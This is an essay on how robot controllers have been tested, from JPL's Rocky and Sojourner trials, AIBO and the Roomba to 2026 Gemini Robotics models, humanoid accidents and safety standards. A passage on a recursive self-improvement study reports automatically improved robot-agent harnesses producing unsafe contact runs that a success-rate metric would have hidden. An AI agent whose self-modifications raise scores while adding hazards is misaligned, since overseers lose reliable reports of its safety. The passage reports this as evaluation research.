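Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time. *Behavior control for robotic exploration of planetary surfaces* (Gat, Desai and colleagues, 1994) describes a series of small robots that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built to show that behavior-based control could do the steering instead. The approach suited small rovers because it needed very little computing.

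The KISS Institute for Practical Robotics' *Rocky* credits Gat and David Miller, among others, with Rocky III's sensors, arm and controller. The controller's code took up about 10 kilobytes on an 8-bit processor. With it, the robot drove over rough ground to a chosen area, looked for soft soil, picked up a sample and put it in a container at its home base. In September 1991, JPL (1991) announced a successful test in the Avawatz Mountains, south of Death Valley, on terrain it described as nearly identical to the two Viking landing sites on Mars. *Behavior control for planetary exploration* (Gat, Behar and colleagues, 1993) reports that a successor, Rocky IV, was by then the baseline design for a Mars mission.

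JPL had therefore chosen the approach before its engineers measured how performance fell as rocks became more closely spaced. *Mars Microrover Navigation* reports those measurements, which Matthies, Gat and colleagues made before the launch. They filled a 4-by-12-meter indoor arena with sand and rocks and tracked the robot with ceiling cameras. Their test vehicle, Rocky 3.2, was a rebuilt Rocky III with essentially the same chassis design, computer and sensors as the Mars rover.

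The robot kept no map, and its steering rule was barely more complicated than a Didabot's. If the sensors detected no hazard, the robot drove forward and turned toward the goal. If they detected a hazard on the left, it turned right on the spot until the way was clear, and it turned left for a hazard on the right. The goal was 7.6 meters away in every run, and in the first three rows of the table the obstacles were rocks 25 to 35 cm across.

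| Terrain | Runs | Reached goal | 95% interval for success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 obstacles per square meter | 12 | 12 | 74 to 100% |
| 0.57 obstacles per square meter | 6 | 6 | 54 to 100% |
| 0.85 obstacles per square meter | 6 | 4 | 22 to 96% |
| Typical Mars terrain, 6% rock cover | 40 | 39 | 87 to 100% |

In one of the two failed runs at the highest density, the robot jammed between two rocks and ran down its batteries. In the other, it could not find a way through.

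The landing site promised to be harder than typical Mars terrain, with rocks covering nearly 20 percent of the ground, about as much as at the Viking 2 site. Pictures from Viking 2 had provided a formula for the number of rocks per square meter that are at least D meters across:

N = 0.013 / D^2.66.

The number of those rocks that count as obstacles depends on what the rover can drive over. A rock that is one-third buried has to be about 23 cm across to stand 15 cm high, which was the rover's ground clearance. With D = 0.23, the formula gives 0.65 obstacles per square meter, a little above the density at which Rocky 3.2 last had a perfect record. If rocks as small as 15 cm across counted as obstacles, the density would be 2.0 per square meter, more than twice the highest the team had tried. The engineers disagreed about which rocks the rover could safely climb, so Matthies and colleagues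 could say only that the site might be difficult.

Even the good result in typical terrain would not have justified a long drive without help. If each 7.6-meter leg succeeds 39 times in 40, independently of the others, a 13-leg drive of about 100 meters succeeds only about 72 percent of the time.

The trials were also a better test of avoiding rocks than of reaching one. A run counted as a success if the robot's own position estimate put it at the goal. The robot made that estimate by dead reckoning, which adds up wheel turns and changes of heading, and the estimate was typically off by 0.69 meters and at worst by 2.45 meters. Many of the successful runs would therefore have ended too far from a particular rock to press an instrument against it.

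### What flew on Sojourner

Sojourner, the 11.5-kilogram rover that landed on Mars on July 4, 1997, avoided rocks reactively, as a subsumption robot does, but used a single control loop instead of parallel modules. Morrison and Nguyen explain in *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* that one loop was sufficient because the rover didn't have enough power to drive and use its radio at the same time. They also added a little memory to the steering rule, so that once the rover had turned one way to avoid a hazard, it kept turning that way. Otherwise, it might have swung back and forth between two rocks.

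Most of the other additions were limits. The rover drove 6.5 cm, stopped, and scanned the ground ahead with lasers before driving on. It ended a drive early if time ran out or, by default, if a bumper touched something or a reading such as its tilt passed a limit. The operators chose how strict those limits were. NASA's *MFEX Rover System and Operations Overview* (1996) adds that the program treated the lander as a hazard, and that the rover would work mainly within 10 meters of it. At regular intervals the rover checked that it could still reach the lander by radio. If it got no answer, it backed up a short distance and tried again.

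Before launch, the software team wrote a program that imitated the lander's side of the radio link, so they could test the rover from command to reply before the real lander was ready. Morrison and Nguyen report that the software performed well in these tests. Their main complaint was that "it sometimes thinks too much", because the software overrode commands when someone had removed a part and forgotten to tell the program. Johnson, also at JPL, describes hardware tests of the rover's thermal behavior under Martian surface conditions.

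Sojourner drove about 100 meters on Mars, moving on 49 of its 83 Martian days, or sols. Wilcox and Nguyen (1997), in *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers*, reconstructed its path from pictures of its tracks. The ground next to the lander had almost no obstacles, so for most of the first 12 sols the operators used simple commands such as Move, which drove the rover a set distance with hazard avoidance switched off. Later, when they expected rocks or drop-offs, they let it find its own way to a waypoint. Wilcox and Nguyen cite sols 24 and 33 as days when it showed that it could handle such terrain.

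*Experiences with operations and autonomy of the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* (Mishkin, Morrison and colleagues, 1998) reports that the rover met all its primary and extended objectives within 30 sols, with people choosing its destinations every day. Biesiadecki, writing later about Mars rovers, cites this paper for the point that the operators greatly underused the autonomy, partly out of general caution. The mission succeeded, but it provided little evidence about how often the avoidance rule would have worked without the operators.

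The worst navigation problem, which tests on Earth had already revealed, was drift in the gyro that measured how fast the rover turned. The team could find no other gyro that fitted the design. Low speed made the problem worse because drift builds up with time, and Sojourner moved at 0.67 cm per second, compared with 15 for Rocky 3.2. Matthies and colleagues calculated that the typical sideways error after 10 meters could rise from 27 cm at the faster speed to as much as 125 cm at the slower one. They concluded that someone would have to correct the rover's position at least every 10 meters.

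On Mars, the operators determined the rover's position and heading at the end of each sol by matching a computer model of the rover to pictures from the lander. Heading errors still averaged about 6.8 percent, and the team switched the gyro off after sol 49.

That decision also changed the tested behavior. The designers had made Sojourner drive in an arc back toward its goal after avoiding a rock, because a robot that turns on the spot can trap itself in a dead end. Without the gyro, the software automatically replaced the arcs with straight drives and turns on the spot. Wilcox and Nguyen report no case in which this trapped the rover. Still, for testing purposes it was a new controller, and it ran for the last 34 sols of the mission. Because operators checked the rover's position every day, a dead end would probably have delayed it by only a day or two.

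### An evolved walk in a consumer robot

Sony's first AIBO for consumers, the ERS-110 of 1999, came with a gait that had evolved on a physical robot. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, 2005) documents both the gait and the method. An evolutionary algorithm ran on the robot's own processor and changed a list of numbers that specified the gait. The robot walked with each candidate gait and scored it using its own sensors. Engineers had written the module that turned the numbers into leg movements, which limited evolution to the gaits that module could produce.

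The first gaits, evolved on a prototype, were somewhat sensitive to that particular robot and its surroundings. Thompson found the same weakness when he moved his tone circuit to another part of the chip. This sensitivity matters more in a product, which has to work on every unit sold and on customers' own floors. The team therefore evolved a more robust trot on the ERS-110.

On both robots, the best evolved gaits were better than those developed by hand, but within a few years hand-tuned gaits were faster. Kohl's *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* lists walking speeds from the robot soccer league, in which more than 25 teams used AIBOs. The gait that Hornby's team published in 1999 reached 170 mm per second, while gaits that three soccer teams tuned by hand in 2003 reached 230 to 254. These speeds come from different models of the robot, and a soccer team needs to be fast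 on only one kind of surface. Staying upright on an unfamiliar carpet matters more than speed for a toy dog in a living room. Since a fall does little harm, its gait also needs much less evidence of reliability than the gait of a robot that carries something heavy or works near stairs.

### The Roomba

In Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*, Joe Jones, one of the Roomba's designers, says he uses behavior-based programming because it responds quickly and runs on cheap computers. Around 2000, position sensors would have added more than $1,000 to the vacuum cleaner's cost, so the Roomba had to work without knowing where it was and couldn't clean in neat parallel rows. In *Robots at the tipping point*, Jones (2006) calls the Roomba the first significant commercial success in consumer robotics and says it used no breakthrough technologies.

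The task is unusually forgiving. In an idealized model where the robot crosses the floor at random, the share of the floor that it has cleaned is

share = 1 − e^(−n),

where n is the total area its brush has passed over, counting repeats, divided by the area of the floor. When n is 1, the robot has cleaned about 63 percent, and when n is 3, about 95 percent. A wrong turn costs a few seconds, and the robot will probably pass the missed spot later. One error could ruin a whole run for Herbert, the can-collecting robot, but the Roomba can make many small errors and still leave a clean floor.

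Real floors are less regular than this model. A robot vacuum can get stuck on a cable or under a sofa, and owners have reported Roombas that drove through pet waste and spread it around the house. The program ran as it would on any other part of the floor, because early Roombas had no sensor that could distinguish the waste from the rest of the floor. An engineer who had tested every module on dust and crumbs would have had no reason to expect this behavior.

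On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder and then chief executive, describes the Roomba as "designed to be inherently safe". This claim is about the machine's construction, so a customer can accept it without knowing how many hours anyone tested the software. A light, slow robot with a bumper can hit a chair leg hundreds of times without doing any damage.

When failures do little damage, a company can also keep testing after the sale. If a million robots each run once a day, a fault that occurs in one run in a million will appear about once a day. No laboratory could run enough trials to find it so quickly. The company still has to hear about the fault, and this method is acceptable only if the first few hundred occurrences hurt nobody.

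### Ten boats in open water

The clearest example of evolved neural networks working outdoors comes from Lisbon. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2016), Duarte, Costa and colleagues evolved controllers in simulation for four tasks: traveling to a set place, spreading out, gathering together, and monitoring an area. They then ran the controllers on up to ten small boats, in water where they could not control the conditions.

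According to Duarte and colleagues, the real boats performed about as well as the simulated ones. The controllers were also scalable, flexible and robust on the real boats, meaning roughly that they coped with changes in swarm size, in conditions and in which boats were working. In a final demonstration, the swarm carried out a complete monitoring mission by combining several evolved controllers.

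This is a much better result than Hasselmann and colleagues got with evolved networks on e-pucks. The gap between simulation and reality may have been smaller for the boats. They located themselves by satellite and shared their positions by radio, so the simulator did not have to reproduce the reflections that small indoor robots' infrared sensors pick up. Boats in open water also seldom crowd together or slide along walls, which the e-puck simulator had handled badly. Wind and currents push boats off course, but a controller that keeps correcting its heading can tolerate a good deal of that. The two teams used different robots, tasks and simulators, so we can't tell from their results which of these differences mattered most.

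A claim of robustness also depends on the kind of breakdown tested. Going by Winfield and Nembrini's analysis of broken robots, switching a boat off entirely would be a mild test, and stopping its motors while it keeps broadcasting would be a harder one.

Duarte and colleagues call the monitoring mission a proof of concept. Their boats left the laboratory, but no one put them to practical use.

### How much of the safety came from the controller?

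In the cases where people relied on the robot, much of the safety came from features that would have protected them from a bad controller too. At full speed, Sojourner's energy of motion was

½ × 11.5 kg × (0.0067 m/s)² ≈ 0.00026 joules,

about as much as a one-gram paper clip gains by falling 2.6 cm on Earth. It could hardly have damaged anything by driving into it. The Roomba and AIBO were faster, but they were still light machines with little power to injure. A humanoid robot for the home may weigh tens of kilograms, so its makers have much less of this protection.

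The real dangers to Sojourner on Mars were getting stuck and tipping over, and driving slowly could not prevent either. To avoid them, the rover relied on its sensors, its operators, and the short distance it had to travel. Matthies and colleagues estimated that the laser scanner would miss about one hazard in 1,000. A rover 48 cm wide that drove 100 meters in a straight line at the expected rock densities would meet between 31 and 96 obstacles, so the chance of missing at least one would be about 3 to 9 percent. The bumpers were there to detect obstacles the scanner missed. Over ten kilometers, the same scanner would almost certainly miss several.

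NASA also accepted more risk than it would have for a mission that depended on the rover. Shishko and Matijevic, in *Summary of Results from the Risk Management program*, call Sojourner a low-cost, high-risk technology demonstration. It had to add as little cost and risk as possible to the rest of the mission, so the lander could have continued its own work if the rover had failed on the first day.

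The trials were still useful, mainly for identifying when operators should intervene. The dead-reckoning tests showed how soon the rover's position estimate would become unreliable, and the runs among rocks showed roughly where the steering rule stopped working. An operator who knows those limits can plan short drives and avoid dense rocks. A few dozen trials can support this use, which is more modest than certifying that a controller is reliable. For AIBO, testing on the robot mostly improved the product, since even a clumsy gait would have been safe.

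These successes are also a poor guide to how well the methods work in general, because failed candidates are seldom documented. In the longer version of their paper, Matthies and colleagues complained that "we have almost no knowledge of actual failure rates" for robotic vehicles. A company that gives up on a robot because it keeps getting stuck has little reason to publish the trials. Some canceled projects are documented, but a cancellation doesn't show whether the controller would have worked. For example, Wilcox and Nguyen described a rover of less than a kilogram that would hop across an asteroid, and Biesiadecki later listed it among the planned missions that did not succeed.

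Suppose 40 teams try to turn such robots into products, and each has a one in ten chance of success, whatever tests it runs. About four will succeed, and a historian who studies only those four will tend to credit their testing. To tell whether the testing helped, the historian would need to know how many of the other 36 robots passed the same tests.

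## How are learned robot policies checked today?

The Roomba and Sojourner could do little damage even when their controllers made mistakes. Learned policies now control robots that have two strong arms, and some of these robots can also walk, so a mistake can do much more harm. Developers provide most of the public information about how they test these policies.

### What developers test before release

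Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are VLAs that run on several makes of robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the team compared models side by side on physical robots, but during development it ran more than 90 percent of its evaluation trials in simulation. The team had matched the simulated scenes to real ones closely enough that the models ranked in much the same order in both. It still needed physical trials to determine how good a model was. Ligot and Birattari had proposed a similar split between simulated and physical trials for robot swarms.

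On July 30, 2026, the company announced Gemini Robotics 2, which can control an entire humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it away on a shelf. The same robot ties knots and seals ziplock bags with five-fingered hands. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) quotes success rates from the company's charts of 89.6 percent for a precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, but only 40 percent for sealing a bag with a five-fingered hand.

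The announcement's text gives no trial counts, so readers can't tell how precise these rates are. If the 40 percent came from 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 19 to 64 percent. With 200 trials, it would run from 33 to 47 percent. The text also doesn't mention blind trials in random order, which *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) treats as best practice for testing robot policies. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, on the trade site humanoid.guide, notes that the release includes no independent test results. Independent tests would be difficult for now because only early-access partners can use the VLA. By contrast, Wang and colleagues could test Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 on their own robot.

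The company also released a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), compares it with its predecessor on two robots that were not part of either model's training until the final stage. The table shows the success rates for each task with the smallest and largest amounts of training data used for that task.

| Robot | Older model, least data | Older model, most data | New model, least data | New model, most data |
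|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The success rates for the SO101 are all multiples of one-fifteenth, and those for the Dexmate are multiples of one-forty-fifth. This suggests 15 and 45 trials, although the real numbers could be larger. With 15 trials, the new model measured 53.3 percent, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 79 percent. The comparison between the two models is more reliable. If they were equally good, a gap as wide as eight successes against one would occur only about 1.4 percent of the time.

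The card excludes the risks of moving around or controlling a whole body, because the company tested the model mainly on two-armed tasks with standing robots. The model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints. The company measured collision rates, quality of motion and performance in unfamiliar conditions for particular robots, but the card gives none of these results. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for the limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that plans tasks and directs the VLA.

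Parada writes that the reasoning model can detect a person nearby and stop the robot safely. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It adds that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot.

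Announcements from other companies often consist mainly of videos. Brooks complains in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* that such videos come with no data on how general the solution is or how many takes the company needed. Some are sped up, and in some a person controls the robot remotely.

### Robots already among people

NEO, a home robot from 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that it was due in American homes at the end of the year and would at first depend on remote operators. On October 25, the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026) described it in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* as on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites a *Wired* report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely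 controlled some of the movements in a demonstration of NEO's hands.

Remote operators can make a robot useful before its policy is reliable, but they make the policy harder to judge. If the policy completes 80 percent of chores alone and an operator steps in to complete 90 percent of the rest, the customer sees a success rate of 98 percent. To judge the policy, a tester would have to know how often the operator took over, and whether the policy asked for help or the operator happened to notice the problem.

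Some recent injuries involved a different kind of controller. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, *Asia Business Daily*, June 5, 2026) reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a kindergarten boy during a martial arts show in Xinjiang. The boy had leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and he was reportedly not seriously hurt. In March, a G1 injured a child at a festival in Shanxi when it swung its arm during a dance.

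Robots in such shows perform programmed moves, so these accidents are not evidence about VLAs. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot in the June accident was functioning "as intended". If so, it passed verification, because it performed the kick its programmers had specified, but failed validation, because nobody had made sure that children stayed out of reach. A fence would have prevented the injury regardless of how good the controller was.

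Neither report gives how many hours such robots have spent near crowds, so we can't calculate an accident rate. Accidents that injure no bystanders probably reach the news only when the video is striking. For example, on August 21, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) described a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks.

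### What has changed since the evolved controllers

An evolved controller had one task, fixed by its fitness formula, so testers knew before the first trial what would count as success. A VLA receives its task as part of its input. If a robot can follow "put the X in the Y" for 100 objects and 20 places, it has 2,000 tasks. Running each one 20 times, at two minutes per trial, would take about eight weeks of nonstop testing and cover only one sentence pattern. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* used more than 700 physical trials for each of three tasks to check its predictions. Some instructions also call for a refusal, which testers of evolved controllers never had to score.

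Camera images are a particular problem for Jakobi's method, because the designer has to list the interactions that a controller may rely on. Two ranges of brightness were enough for the Sussex gantry, but nobody can list everything a large network might use to find a cup in a color image, such as the cup's shadow or the edge of the table. Designers can vary the features they think of, but policies often remain sensitive to others. In the *X2Real Technical Report*, even the best of four policies fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent success in simulated conditions outside its training.

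The older robots mostly did their tasks without handling anything. A Khepera avoided walls, and e-pucks gathered on patches of floor, so their simulators could leave out most of the physics of contact. A robot that packs boxes spends much of its time touching things. Wang and colleagues found that even their carefully matched simulator unavoidably differed from the real world in friction, sensor noise and the way materials deform under pressure. They therefore trained a separate version of each policy for the simulator.

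Training on demonstrations also provides no score from trials of the robot's own behavior, which evolution produced automatically for every controller. It measures only how closely the VLA's outputs match the recorded movements. That measure can't replace a success rate, because an error of half a centimeter may be harmless when the arm is well above the table but knock over a glass when the arm is next to one. Cliff and colleagues traced signals through their networks unit by unit, which isn't possible in a network with billions of weights.

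Frequent updates conflict with Brooks's rule of never altering a tested layer, even when they change something other than the network's weights. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose harness, the software and stored facts around its AI model, went through repeated automatic improvements. Seven test runs were unsafe, all with improved versions. In each, the back of the right finger, which sat 12 mm below the fingertip, made the first contact. In six of these runs, the robot had moved its fingertip to 12 mm above the table, leaving the back of the finger a fraction of a millimeter from the surface, which it touched as the gripper closed.

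The robot's tools reported only the position of the fingertip. To keep out guesses, the harness could include only facts that the tools had reported, so this hazard was left out too. The original version may not have been inherently safer, because it reached its request limit more often and so grasped less often. But a developer who watched only the success rate would have approved the improvements.

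### Standards and the law

Safety standards for robots mostly regulate safety functions, such as stopping when a person crosses a light beam, and limit how often the parts that perform them may fail. At performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, dangerous failures must occur less than once in a million hours on average. Demonstrating this by running the robot would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of sensors, switches and processors. They have no such calculation for how often a neural network overlooks a person.

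*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes safety tests of service robots meant for a library, a pedestrian underpass and a park. Testers checked both the camera and the bumper of the library robot, a Pepper, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. In the park scenario, the robot's vision detected a standing child but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. The team ran functional tests, which show whether a device works when tried, but did not calculate an overall failure rate for the safety functions.

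These are the main rules for the robots in question:

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Published in 2014 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft as of September 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 |

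ISO 10218 applies to a factory arm whether a VLA or an ordinary program controls it. If something goes wrong, the usual remedy is to stop the arm and cut its power, which is safe because brakes hold the arm in place. A walking robot falls over if its power is cut, so the standard for robots that balance actively has to deal with this. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, still lists that standard as a committee draft, which means it needs at least one more draft and vote before publication.

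*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a setup in which a Unitree G1 moved small cubes between two stations in a partly enclosed area of about 3 by 1.5 meters, with a light curtain across the open side. To stop the robot, the safety controller sent it a message and left the power on. The robot still relied on its own walking policy to stop without falling, so certifying the light curtain and the safety controller would not be enough to ensure a safe stop.

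Another approach is to put the robot in a position where a fall does less harm. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reported on September 20 that the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall, but its sensors still have to detect the person in time.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Because the rule concerns parts that perform a safety function, it may not apply to a VLA whose robot relies on a separate, conventional device to stop. It is also debatable whether a network is "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after the sale.

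The regulation also prohibits control systems of this kind, and autonomous ones, from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A factory can define both fairly easily for an arm in a cell. The maker of a home robot that accepts any spoken request would have to define its task so broadly that the requirement would rule out very little.

### Does 99.9 percent reliability take ten years?

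According to Brooks's third law, a rule of thumb published in July 2024, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before engineers know its limits well enough for it to work 99.9 percent of the time. Each additional nine takes about ten more years, so 99.99 percent would take twenty. These differences matter to customers because a home robot that does 50 chores a day would fail every other day at 99 percent reliability, and about once every 20 days at 99.9 percent.

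A tester could run 3,000 trials in 100 hours. Brooks argues that the ten years go into discovering how customers' surroundings differ from the laboratory, where graduate students do everything they can to make a demonstration work. Engineers then have to change the product to prevent each failure from happening again. By this standard, Allen's few hours of wandering in the 1980s only began to validate it.

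Brooks bases the rule on nearly five decades of experience, not on a systematic count. The rule has at least one apparent exception, Sony's AIBO, though a toy dog can fall over without hurting anyone. Sony sold the AIBO with an evolved gait in 1999, only five years after Floreano and Mondada reported evolving a controller on a physical Khepera.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks applies the rule to humanoids. He quotes plans by Figure and Tesla to train robots on video of people doing everyday tasks, and objects that video leaves out touch. In an experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it, and about four times as long when her fingertips were numb. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and prepare those signals, and that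 no comparable tradition exists for touch.

This argument is stronger against learning from video alone than against learned dexterity in general. When readers suggested other kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that he was objecting to the plan to use only ordinary cameras. According to 钟, the sensors in NEO's hands measure pressure and slipping, so the objection doesn't apply equally to every developer. Another reader pointed out that language models became fluent without direct experience of what words refer to. However, those models had far more text to learn from than robots have recordings of skilled hands.

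Brooks also argues that larger walking robots are more dangerous when they fall. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy for the same movements. A fall releases about 16 times as much energy because the body is eight times heavier and drops twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe for close contact beyond 2036 unless new types of mechanical systems are developed.

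Brooks discloses a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Humanoid developers have an interest in the opposite answer. A commenter who appeared to be writing for Agility defended as conservative a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its work cell in an industrial setting. Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative "until they are not".

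In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any ordinary, cluttered American home. He says the homes in the videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. If he is right, the ten years for that ability have not begun.

The developers base their case on faster learning and on data from robots in use. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 failed in 24.4 percent of its Dexmate trials, compared with 66.7 percent for its predecessor, a reduction by a factor of about 2.7. If every new version achieved the same reduction, the sixth would succeed in 99.9 percent of trials on those tasks. With one version a year, that would take six years instead of ten. But the remaining failures may well be harder to remove than the earlier ones, and these tests don't cover the variety of conditions in people's homes.

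Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives examples of slow adoption, such as self-driving cars, which he first saw demonstrated in a talk in 1987. When a reader suggested to him in August 2026 that development cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, he replied that people always believe their own time is different. His reply is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the pace can't change.

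钟 describes 1X's strategy as putting its robot in homes early, collecting data there and gradually making the robot more capable. As with the Roomba, a large fleet would reveal rare failures much faster than laboratory trials could. However, only chores that the policy did without an operator count as evidence of its reliability, and that record has to start again whenever the policy is updated.

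Field data can also lead a company to restrict what its robots do. Brooks reports that Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after safety incidents.
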